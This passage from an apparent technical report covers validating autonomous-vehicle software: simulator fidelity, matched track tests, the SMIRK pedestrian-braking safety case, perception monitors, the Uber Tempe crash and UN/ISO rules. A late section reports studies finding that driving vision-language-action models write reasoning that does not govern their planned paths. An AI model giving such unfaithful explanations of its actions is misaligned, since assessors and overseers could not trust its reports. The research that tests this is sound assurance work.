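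Other road users in the simulator have to react realistically. If every simulated driver brakes to let the car in, a planner that pushes into gaps will look safe. The simulator also has to reproduce timing accurately, including the delays of the car's own hardware.

No simulator gets all of this right, and few claims need it to:

| Claim | What has to match closely | What can be simple |
|---|---|---|
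| The car chooses safe gaps when merging | How other drivers speed up, slow down and give way | Sensors; a list of objects will do |
| The car stops in time once it decides to brake | Brake delay, tyre grip, slope, computing time | The look of the scene |
| The software detects a pedestrian at night | Lighting, clothing, lens and sensor noise | Brakes and tyres |
| The car crashes less than once in a million kilometres | All of the above, and how often each situation occurs | Very little |

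*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners also thought a simulation good enough for testing planning might be unsuitable for testing perception. They named materials and reflections among the things that are still hard to reproduce. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, accepts idealised perception in its virtual tests. That is reasonable for that procedure, but Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that a good result doesn't show how robust the perception is.

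### The procedure

1. State the use. The team writes down the claim that the simulation will support, such as "the car stops for pedestrians from up to 60 km/h on dry, level roads".
2. List the limits. These include whatever the simulator leaves out, such as worn brakes, and the range of conditions for which the team has real measurements.
3. Set a tolerance before anyone sees the results. Afterwards it is tempting to choose one that the simulator happens to meet.
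4. Run matched tests. The team repeats the same scenarios several times on the track and in simulation, at the edges of the range as well as in the middle. It also records what really happened on the track and feeds those values back into the simulator. Otherwise, a dummy pedestrian that sets off late will look like a simulator error.
5. Compare the two, starting with the brake response and working through speed and stopping distance to the verdict. Engineers who tuned the brake model on ten track runs need other runs to check it.
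6. Re-validate after changes. A new brake unit, sensor position, simulator version or retrained network can all undo an earlier match.

The last step could take a great deal of work if every update meant repeating everything. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue in their review for methods that identify which evidence a change affects. A team can do that only if it has recorded which claim depends on which comparison. A new camera would require new perception comparisons, but the team could keep the braking results. The physical equipment also needs repeated checks. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* calls for recurring proof that test environments are still suitable, including hardware calibration.

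### One braking test in both worlds

Suppose the team wants to know whether the car can stop from 54 km/h (15 m/s) for a pedestrian 19 metres ahead. On the track, a painted line marks the pedestrian's position and the road beyond it is empty, so the car can overrun safely. The software commands full braking at time zero. The simulated brakes take effect after 0.2 seconds and the real ones after 0.3 seconds. Both cars then slow at 7.5 m/s².

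| Time | Simulated speed | Measured speed | Simulated gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.0 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 19.0 m | 19.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 12.8 m/s | 13.5 m/s | 11.8 m | 11.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 9.0 m/s | 9.8 m/s | 6.4 m | 5.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 5.3 m/s | 6.0 m/s | 2.8 m | 1.9 m |
| 2.0 s | 1.5 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 1.2 m | −0.2 m |
| 2.3 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 1.0 m | −0.5 m |

The two speed curves differ by 0.65 m/s on average, about 4 per cent of the starting speed, so a team with a 5 per cent tolerance would accept the simulator. But the simulated car stops a metre short of the pedestrian, while the real one would hit the pedestrian at about 10 km/h.

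The team should have set its tolerance on the final gap, because the verdict depends on it. The tolerance should also cover the whole range of speeds, because the missing tenth of a second amounts to 1.5 metres at 54 km/h but 3.6 metres at 130 km/h. Averaging over several tests can hide errors completely. If the simulated car stops 1.5 metres too early on dry roads and 1.5 metres too late on wet ones, its average error is zero.

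The effect of the error depends on how many runs end close to the limit. If 1,000 simulated runs finish with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres, and the simulator overstates each gap by 1.5 metres, about 150 of the passes would be collisions in reality. The proportion will be higher in an automated search for failures, because it collects runs near the limit.

In this case, adding a tenth of a second to the brake model easily fixes the problem. Real stops still vary, perhaps by 0.4 metres either way, so a simulated car that stops 0.3 metres short has neither passed nor failed. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest in their review that testers treat such results as unresolved and use them to decide what to test physically. This seems the right policy, and it also reserves limited track time for the cases the simulator is least able to resolve.

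Small errors in separate models can add up. If the lidar model also leaves out a tenth of a second, the combined error makes the simulated car stop three metres too early. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) looked at five approaches to assessing credibility and found that all were designed for single models, with no settled way to extend them to an assembled simulation. Until there is one, the team has to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

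### What matched experiments have found

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports an early matched experiment with a full-size car, a Lincoln running Apollo. The team built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated the car turning right while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated and walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team then tested seven cases on the track, using a motor to pull a dummy across the road.

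| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Same verdict on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5 per cent) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3 per cent) |

The simulator and track verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83 per cent. Only six track runs were unsafe, so predicting "safe" every time would have been right in 17. The simulator was much more useful for choosing which cases to test on the track. Cases that were unsafe in simulation failed there more than nine times as often as the rest. This is very helpful because setting up the track alone takes eight people half a day.

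The individual runs are less reassuring. In one case the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian. The distance was similar in two of the three track runs, but in the third it was 1.94 metres, as Apollo switched between giving way and going first. Another track run counted as unsafe by only six centimetres.

Some of the mismatch came from the track itself, since a person started the dummy by hand after a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated each of four track runs five times, using the values recorded on the track. They measured the largest deviation between two drives, counting one metre as equal to one second. The real drives differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11 units, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4, so random variation between runs could not fully explain the mismatch. The simulated car turned more sharply than the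 real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) could run many more comparisons in *Mind the Gap!* because their car was a 1:16 scale model on an 11-metre track. They tested three lane-keeping networks with 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths, which gave 285 pairs of runs, one in simulation and one on the track. The outcomes matched in only 165 pairs (58 per cent), although the car left the track in a similar number of simulated runs (197) and physical runs (206). A simulator can therefore get the total number of failures nearly right and still predict poorly which tests will fail.

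However, some of the disagreement in that experiment may come from training rather than from the simulator, because the researchers trained each network separately for the two worlds, using simulated images for one and real images for the other. Each pair also consisted of only one lap in each world, so the experiment does not show how much the outcome varied by chance.

A later experiment does more to explain where the disagreement comes from. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small car round indoor courses with obstacles. They compared ordinary driving with three alternatives: full simulation, a real car that received only simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, in which software inserts virtual objects into the real car's sensor data. They tested two driving systems, one a neural network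 that steered from camera images and the other a system that used a depth sensor and had separate modules for perception, planning and control. The table gives failures out of total runs.

| System and course | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
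| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation gave the right number of failures in three of the six rows. In the other three, the number was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Using a real car with simulated sensors barely helped, but mixed reality gave the right number in all six rows.

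To find the cause of the depth-sensor failures, the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, so perception was at fault. The simulator had not revealed this because its sensor data was clean. The simulated vehicle's motion was also inaccurate, though on these courses that mattered less than the clean sensor data. With the same throttle, the simulated vehicle travelled 30 per cent further than the real one, and its left turns were 45 per cent too tight.

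The ranking may not hold for full-size cars. The small test car needed only 18 centimetres to brake, whereas at motorway speed an error in the brakes can easily decide the outcome. Both systems also ran on the same workstation in every kind of test, which removed most timing differences. The sample was small too. Four failures in eight runs is consistent with a true failure rate between about 16 and 84 per cent, so the perfect match for mixed reality was partly luck.

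Thorough comparisons of this kind are scarce. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies, 76 per cent of which try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 report more than one of four types of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Researchers need at least two of these types to show that a flaw in a simulated sensor changes a verdict, but even two don't prove that the flaw caused the change.

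### Reconstructed and generated worlds

Since perception accounts for so much of the gap, developers have worked hard to make simulated sensor data from real recordings. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a recorded street as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the original camera images. It can then render the street from positions the car never occupied, so testers can use it in closed-loop tests, which they can't do with a plain replay.

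*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes how one developer checked its simulator. The team ran its onboard software in reconstructions of 50 recorded clips, in which the car followed another vehicle or had one cut in front of it, and measured how far each simulated drive drifted from the real one. It compared this with the drift when the software skipped perception and used object data from the real drive instead. The team concluded that it could now run perception inside the simulation. The comparison is sensible for those two situations, but a small drift is weak evidence about perception, because the car would follow the same path even if the software missed a cyclist on the pavement.

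Reconstructions also get worse away from the recorded route, because they have to show things the camera didn't record, such as the area behind a parked van. *AETHER* (2026), a testbed built on reconstructed scenes, measures this by comparing images on the recorded path with images three metres to the side, nearly a lane's width. It checks how realistic the images are and how well each driving program's own detector works on them. On the recorded path, it also compares the routes the program plans from rendered and real images. A swerve round an obstacle can easily take a car three metres off its recorded path, so a simulator that was accurate only on that path would be least reliable in the emergencies that testers care about most.

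A generative world model can simulate a scene that was never recorded. It learns from large amounts of video how the world looks and changes, then produces new sensor data step by step as the car drives. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and adapted to produce lidar as well as camera data. Engineers can control it by changing the car's driving, the road layout or the other road users, or by describing a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. The model can also replay a real drive along a different route, and Waymo reports that it stays realistic where pure reconstructions do not.

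Simulation is useful for rare events, such as meeting an elephant on the road, because nobody can collect enough real examples. But that also means there is little real sensor data to check the simulated elephant against. Waymo's model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. Since a dashcam doesn't record lidar, the model has to infer distances and reflections from what it learned from other data. Waymo's announcement shows impressive scenes but gives no measured comparison with its real sensors.

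A failure in a generated scene is more useful than a pass. If the car drives into a generated elephant, engineers can investigate the failure, perhaps with a large dummy on a track. If the car stops, they have learned only that it can handle an elephant as the model generates it. Even a thousand such passes are not independent evidence, because any mistake in the model affects them all.

A simulated image can also look realistic to a person yet differ from a real one in ways that affect the network's output, because the network may depend on fine texture or noise that nobody notices. Even when the network gets both images right, it may do so for different reasons. For example, it might detect a real pedestrian by the legs and a simulated one by an unusually crisp shadow. The simulation would then be no guide to how well the network detects pedestrians on an overcast day.

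Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested whether perception networks rely on the same evidence in real and synthetic images. They compared which parts of matched images decided a network's output. For all three perception systems they examined, similar appearance and matching outputs were at best weak and inconsistent signs that the network had relied on the same evidence. When they planted a known difference, their method found it but a comparison of outputs did not. They offer the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. Testers could use it to choose which simulated scenes to check against real images first.

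### What the UN rules ask for

Regulators now expect manufacturers to document this work. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving systems (UNECE, 2026). A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, went to the same session for a vote. UNECE's proposal for that text requires a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing. An amendment circulated by UNECE on 10 June adds paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which requires manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator and the models and programs connected to it. A company that uses one toolchain for planning and another for perception has to describe both.

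London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, gives a fuller account of the draft. Manufacturers must also state their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, give numerical estimates of error, and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of fidelity and asks instead for quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and so benefits from strict requirements, but the list is close to what a careful team would write down anyway. For the braking test above, the entry might read:

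| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Full braking from 30 to 60 km/h on dry, level, straight roads |
| Limitations | No validation on wet roads, on slopes or with worn brakes |
| Assumption | Brakes at normal working temperature |
| Error | Final gap within 0.4 m of the measured value |
| Discrepancy | Simulated brakes responded 0.1 s too early; corrected and re-tested |

The lack of a fixed fidelity level is probably right, because the fidelity needed varies so much between claims, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) is meant to help. It sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, and covers frameworks for judging simulation credibility. According to UNECE, the working party on automated vehicles asked in September for the draft to go forward for possible adoption in March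 2027.

Assessors may run simulations to confirm a manufacturer's results. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, these tests should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. Draft wording published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lets assessors vary the starting conditions or test at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), provided that the toolchain can simulate those conditions and the results remain comparable with the manufacturer's. A manufacturer that states the scope too broadly has to defend results it never validated, while too narrow a scope leaves the assessor with very little to check in simulation and a need for more track tests.

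Driver-assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver supervises, must meet similar demands. The UN regulation that covers them, published by UNECE, has its own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

Much of the evidence that a simulator can be trusted comes from the companies under assessment, which weakens the assessment. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* found that existing approaches rely largely on self-reported information, which is a particular problem when a supplier delivers a model but keeps its test data private. ASAM is working on standard ways to measure simulation quality and exchange information about it, but had not released a standard by October 2026. In the meantime, an assessor can ask for the raw traces from a few matched tests, choose one more scenario within the declared scope, and watch the manufacturer run it on the track.

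## Testing perception and other learned functions

Testers need realistic sensor data, simulated or recorded, to give the perception software. They also need to know what the software should report, and for a learned function nobody can write that down completely. Developers train a neural network by giving it labelled examples and adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The finished network contains no readable rule for what a pedestrian is.

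### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A full specification of "recognise pedestrians" would have to state, for every possible image, whether it contains a pedestrian and where. Even a small camera image has about 360,000 pixels, and no known formula separates the pixels of a person in a dark coat from those of a dark post. The word "pedestrian" is also vague. Engineers have to decide whether it includes a person in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter or somebody climbing out of a parked car, and no list of such cases will be complete. Uber's software had one class for pedestrians and another for bicyclists, and a woman walking with a bicycle did not fit neatly into either.

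Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of the code their tests run, because a line that never ran may contain a bug. In a neural network, almost every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, so one picture of an empty road runs nearly all the code. The learned behaviour is in the weights, and using a weight doesn't show that its value is right. Some researchers instead measure neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that a set of test images activates. This figure varies with the images, but the same units can be active when the network's answer is wrong.

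Retraining a model on new examples can also change its answers to old ones, because many weights contribute to each answer. For example, a detector might miss 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians, then only 150 after developers retrain it with more night-time images. It may have fixed 150 of the old misses and added 100 new ones, perhaps people in bright raincoats whom it used to detect reliably. The lower total doesn't show these new misses, so teams have to repeat their release tests after retraining.

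### SMIRK and the AMLAS method

Engineers replace the missing specification with measurable requirements, data that represent the operational design domain (ODD), and a written argument that the two are sufficient. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) set out a six-stage method for this in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the method to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and published the code, the data and the whole safety case for the learned part.

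SMIRK runs only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object with a time to collision (TTC) below four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a network that draws a box round each pedestrian it detects. A monitor then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few rules reject implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. The ODD is deliberately narrow: a rural road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

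| AMLAS stage | What the team does | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which safety requirements fall on the learned part | Detect pedestrians on a collision course; reject anything else |
| 2. Requirements | Makes them measurable | For example, miss at most 7 per cent of images within 50 m |
| 3. Data | Derives data requirements and builds three separate sets | 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, 100 with simple shapes |
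| 4. Learning | Trains a model and tests it internally | 139,526 internal test images |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently on unused data | 208,884 images, with a different company in charge |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and tests the whole system | 38 scenarios, repeated with values shifted by up to 10 per cent |

The scoping stage links the network to hazards on the road. Borg and colleagues identified two, missing a pedestrian and braking for a "ghost". They considered a miss more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do almost nothing about a car that brakes by itself. In the second stage, engineers translate requirements from ordinary language into geometric limits. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing "in their correct position". For the network, this means that the box it draws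 around a pedestrian may be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

Each condition in the ODD determines what data is required. SMIRK's images had to show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, from every angle, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h. Adding night to the ODD would mean collecting night images across the same distances and angles. Teams also have to decide what counts as a balanced dataset. Men are 39 per cent of Sweden's population but 57 per cent of the pedestrians killed there. Borg and colleagues started roughly from the share of deaths, then raised the proportion of women to reduce the risk of bias, so men made up 50 per cent of the pedestrian data.

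The test data must be independent of the training data. At 10 frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. SMIRK's team instead split the data by the simulator's eight human figures, using three for training, two for the internal tests and three for the final verification. With real recordings, a team can split by drive, place or date.

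### What the results show

Testers score a detector by comparing its box with the true one. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and SMIRK's team counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the network draws the same box 15 pixels to one side, the IoU is 2,500 / 5,500, or 0.45. This detection counts as a false positive even though a pedestrian is standing there. Borg and colleagues found that this confused newcomers, and they recommend training the project team on what the scores mean.

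These are the verification results, first for the network alone and then with the monitor switched on:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

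Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its monitor meets every requirement. However, they checked the last row against a limit of 3 per cent, while their written requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences be free of such misses. Neither version meets the written requirements, because the network alone has too many false positives and the monitored version loses pedestrians for too long. To their credit, the team published enough for an outsider to find this, which few developers do.

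Overall figures also hide weak spots, so testers divide the data into slices, such as night, rain, children or partly hidden people, and score each separately. The table shows the share of pedestrian images SMIRK missed in several slices of the verification data, at all distances unless otherwise stated.

| Slice | Pedestrian images | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
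| Within 50 m | 86,856 | 0.19% | 3.4% |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 16% | 22% |
| Man | 67,609 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 67,569 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The child's figures are less alarming than they look, because almost all those misses were beyond 80 metres, where a child covers very few pixels and SMIRK's requirements don't apply. The misses at the edge of the image matter more. That slice holds only half a per cent of the images, but they show people entering or leaving the camera's view, and the car has little time to react when somebody steps in from the side at close range.

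A slice can contain too little variety to support general conclusions. The verification set had only one "man" figure, a construction worker, so that row of results is weak evidence of performance on men in general.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A run-time monitor checks, while the car is driving, whether an input is too unlike the training data to trust. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests something new. The monitor couldn't pick out odd objects when it was given the whole image, because the background dominated the error, so the team gave it only the area around each detection. The team also switched it off within 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

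On the internal test data, the monitor cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13, while misses rose only from 173 to 193. On the independent verification data, it cut false positives from 330 to 23, but misses rose from 210 to 2,972. Most of the extra misses were images of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training data dressed like him. The monitor was working as designed when it rejected a real person for looking unfamiliar, and the internal test data had not revealed this problem.

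The benefit was also smaller than it appears. About half of the 330 false positives were children whose bounding boxes fit badly, and braking for them would have been right. The rest were pyramids, which are rare on country roads. Song and colleagues cite a review of 64 papers that considered this kind of "safety cage" promising, and SMIRK's monitor did reject every simple shape. A tester should still try strange objects that turn up on roads, such as deer or fallen cargo, and measure both how many of them a monitor catches and how many ordinary people it rejects.

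How a system responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. SMIRK does not brake for an object it judges unfamiliar, and it keeps rejecting an object once it has rejected it, so one wrong decision can make it ignore a pedestrian for the whole encounter. An automated driving system (ADS) could slow down instead, and a false alarm would then delay the trip.

### Two per cent of frames

Suppose a detector working at 10 frames a second misses a pedestrian in 2 per cent of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given second would be 0.02 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 100,000 trillion, which is small enough to ignore.

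Now suppose that the detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because of their clothing, and misses the others in 1 per cent of frames. Its frame score is almost the same, with a miss rate of 1.99 per cent (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01). But in one encounter in 100, it now misses the pedestrian for a full second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

Missed detections tend to cluster, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next. With the monitor on, SMIRK missed 2.0 per cent of images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, about 0.4 per cent of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 2.3 per cent, about six times as high.

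Testers should count encounters as well as frames, and report the longest gap in detection during each encounter. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses a pedestrian for an entire encounter less than 1 per cent of the time, they need about 300 independent encounters without such a miss. Thousands of frames of the same person count as one encounter. SMIRK's 202,712 pedestrian images came from 1,848 scenarios, all of which used the same three human figures.

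### Detected but not understood

NTSB investigators found that Uber's perception software tracked the pedestrian in Tempe from the first radar contact until the crash. The software would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected an object. It failed in how it interpreted the detections from one moment to the next.

The radar had estimated the pedestrian's speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later as an unknown object, the software treated her as new, with no history and no speed. A second later it reclassified her as a "vehicle" and again started without a history. At walking pace she would have moved about 1.4 metres across the road in that second, enough to show that she was crossing.

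Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the software switched her classification several times between "vehicle" and "other". After each switch, it predicted that she would stay where she was. Whenever the "vehicle" label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only from the observed movement of an object it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

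Test operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this. The NTSB named Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict such crossings. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is encouraging, although Uber already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

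Two simple measurements would have exposed the weakness beforehand: how often an object's class changes during an encounter, and how far the object is from the position predicted for it two seconds earlier.

### Weighting errors and closing the loop

A perception score usually gives every error the same weight, but some errors affect driving far more than others. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Its brakes respond after 0.3 seconds and then slow it at 7 m/s². The table shows what happens if the detector misses the pedestrian in the first few frames.

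| Consecutive misses | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Stops 2 m short |
| 2 | 0.2 s | Hits the pedestrian at 11 km/h |
| 5 | 0.5 s | Hits at 30 km/h |
| 10 | 1 s | Hits at 46 km/h |

With the pedestrian 80 metres away, even ten misses would leave the car plenty of room. Testers can use calculations like this to weight errors by the speed of the resulting impact. They should also weight false detections by their consequences, since one beside the road may have no effect while one in the lane can cause an emergency stop.

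The weights are only estimates until testers run the whole loop. SMIRK braked in all 25 of its basic pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. The other two still counted as passes because the criterion only required the system to start braking. In one of them, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, initially travelling at 16 m/s, hit her at 15.99 m/s. Full braking from the beginning would have slowed it to roughly 5 m/s. The recorded delay was zero, but the team measured it from when the radar first reported a short time to collision, so any earlier delay would not appear. Testers would have noticed this run if the criterion had been based on impact speed.

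### Altered images and injected errors

Metamorphic testing gets round the lack of a full specification by checking how two outputs relate. The tester may not know the correct steering angle for an image, but knows that slightly dimming the image shouldn't change it much. Useful relations for a driving system include:

- If the image gets slightly darker, the boxes stay where they are.
- If an editor removes the pedestrian, the box disappears and the car no longer brakes for it.
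- If an object's label changes but its movement doesn't, its predicted path continues smoothly.

The last relation would have failed on Uber's software.

DeepTest (2018) made the approach well known in driving research. According to Borg and colleagues, the tool transformed original images, looked for violated relations in steering networks from the online school Udacity, and tried to raise neuron coverage. DeepXplore (2017) instead searched for images on which similar networks disagreed. Both methods find suspicious behaviour without new image labels, but a network that makes the same mistake before and after an image is transformed will pass. The relation can also be wrong. For example, a car should slow down in thick fog, so a changed output may be correct.

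A changed output on one image may not affect how the car drives, so testers need to repeat the important cases in closed loop. Scale-model experiments by Stocco and colleagues showed that even closed-loop results don't always carry over from simulation to a physical car.

Testers can also inject misses, position errors or changing labels into the planner's object list, but these errors must follow the pattern of real ones. If testers delete 2 per cent of detections at random, a pedestrian will hardly ever disappear for more than two frames, and the planner will probably pass. Deleting 1 per cent of pedestrians for a whole second is a much harder test, even though it removes a smaller share of detections.

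### ISO/PAS 8800

SMIRK's safety case came before the car industry had its own specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). The specification covers safety-related AI in production vehicles, with a focus on machine learning, and addresses unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

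ISO/PAS 8800 is used alongside two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers first decide which parts ISO 26262 still covers unchanged, and that systems with complex sensors also need ISO 21448. In SMIRK, a dead radar unit would fall under ISO 26262. Missing a person at the edge of the image is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on the detection network and its data.

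*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a process similar to AMLAS. It begins with a safety argument and AI safety requirements, followed by data management and model development, and the team repeats the cycle as it learns more. The requirements draw on the definition of the possible inputs and on insufficiencies that appear in use. A record like SMIRK's log of known errors, which includes errors involving distant children and people at the edge of the image, would inform these requirements.

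*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component, which it argues nobody has done for Level 3 systems. SMIRK has the same gap, because its team took the 93 per cent target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it was workable. A risk-based target would instead be derived from the acceptable rate of collisions. If a car may hit one pedestrian in 10 million kilometres and has to brake for one every 10,000 kilometres, it can fail in only one encounter in 1,000. A detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians for the whole encounter would fail ten times too often, however well it scored on individual frames.

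### When one network maps sensors to motion

Many of these tests rely on an object list passed from perception to planning. An end-to-end system may not have one, because a single network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes such systems as simpler, with fewer components, but hard to interpret. Without this list, testers have fewer interfaces to check and cannot inject a changing object label. When a drive fails, they can tell that the network made an error, but not what the error was.

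Supporters argue that the interfaces themselves introduce errors. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that modular software was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, it is hard to write a rule for how long to wait behind a delivery van before crossing the centre line. Wayve, another developer, argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities.

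Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate and a car cannot undo a mistake (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Both companies are defending their own products, and their designs are more similar than the argument suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers can train end to end but that also outputs explicit objects and road features.

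In the Tempe crash, a hand-written rule discarded the pedestrian's history, which a network that learned from whole sequences might have kept. But because the software had separate stages with readable outputs, investigators could reconstruct the failure and Uber could correct the rule. For safety assurance, a design with readable intermediate outputs seems better, provided that testers confirm the car's motion depends on them, because a network can show a pedestrian in one output and fail to account for the pedestrian in another.

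The same caution applies to written explanations. Some newer systems, vision-language-action models, write out their reasoning as well as planning a path. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether the reasoning affected the plan. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route reduced them sharply. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasoning for the same scene, such as emergency braking or hard acceleration. Two models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, planned nearly identical paths each time, as long as they had either the images or the car's past motion.

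*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests that training favours going straight from images to a path because this is easier to learn than going through the text. A model can therefore write "slowing for the pedestrian" while it slows for some other reason. These findings come from particular research models, and a path can be safe even if the explanation is wrong. But an assessor shouldn't accept an explanation as evidence without testing it.

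*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes one such test, which removes the object that the reasoning picked out and checks whether the new reasoning and path respond. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tries to fix the problem in training by rewarding a model for faithful reasoning as well as an accurate path. Delay is another problem with language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines late steering as a hazard and finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. Waymo (2026) uses fast processing for immediate control and a slower vision-language model for complicated scenes.

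Formal proof is not yet a substitute for testing these networks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence consists mostly of benchmark results, and expects practical systems to need a run-time safety envelope, a separate mechanism that monitors or limits what the network proposes. For example, the envelope might reject any path that breaks a minimum following distance. But if it gets its object list from the same network, it will also miss any pedestrian the network misses. An envelope with its own radar or lidar input avoids that dependence but brings back false alarms, the problem that led Uber to suppress braking.

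## Testing driver assistance on the track and with a human driver

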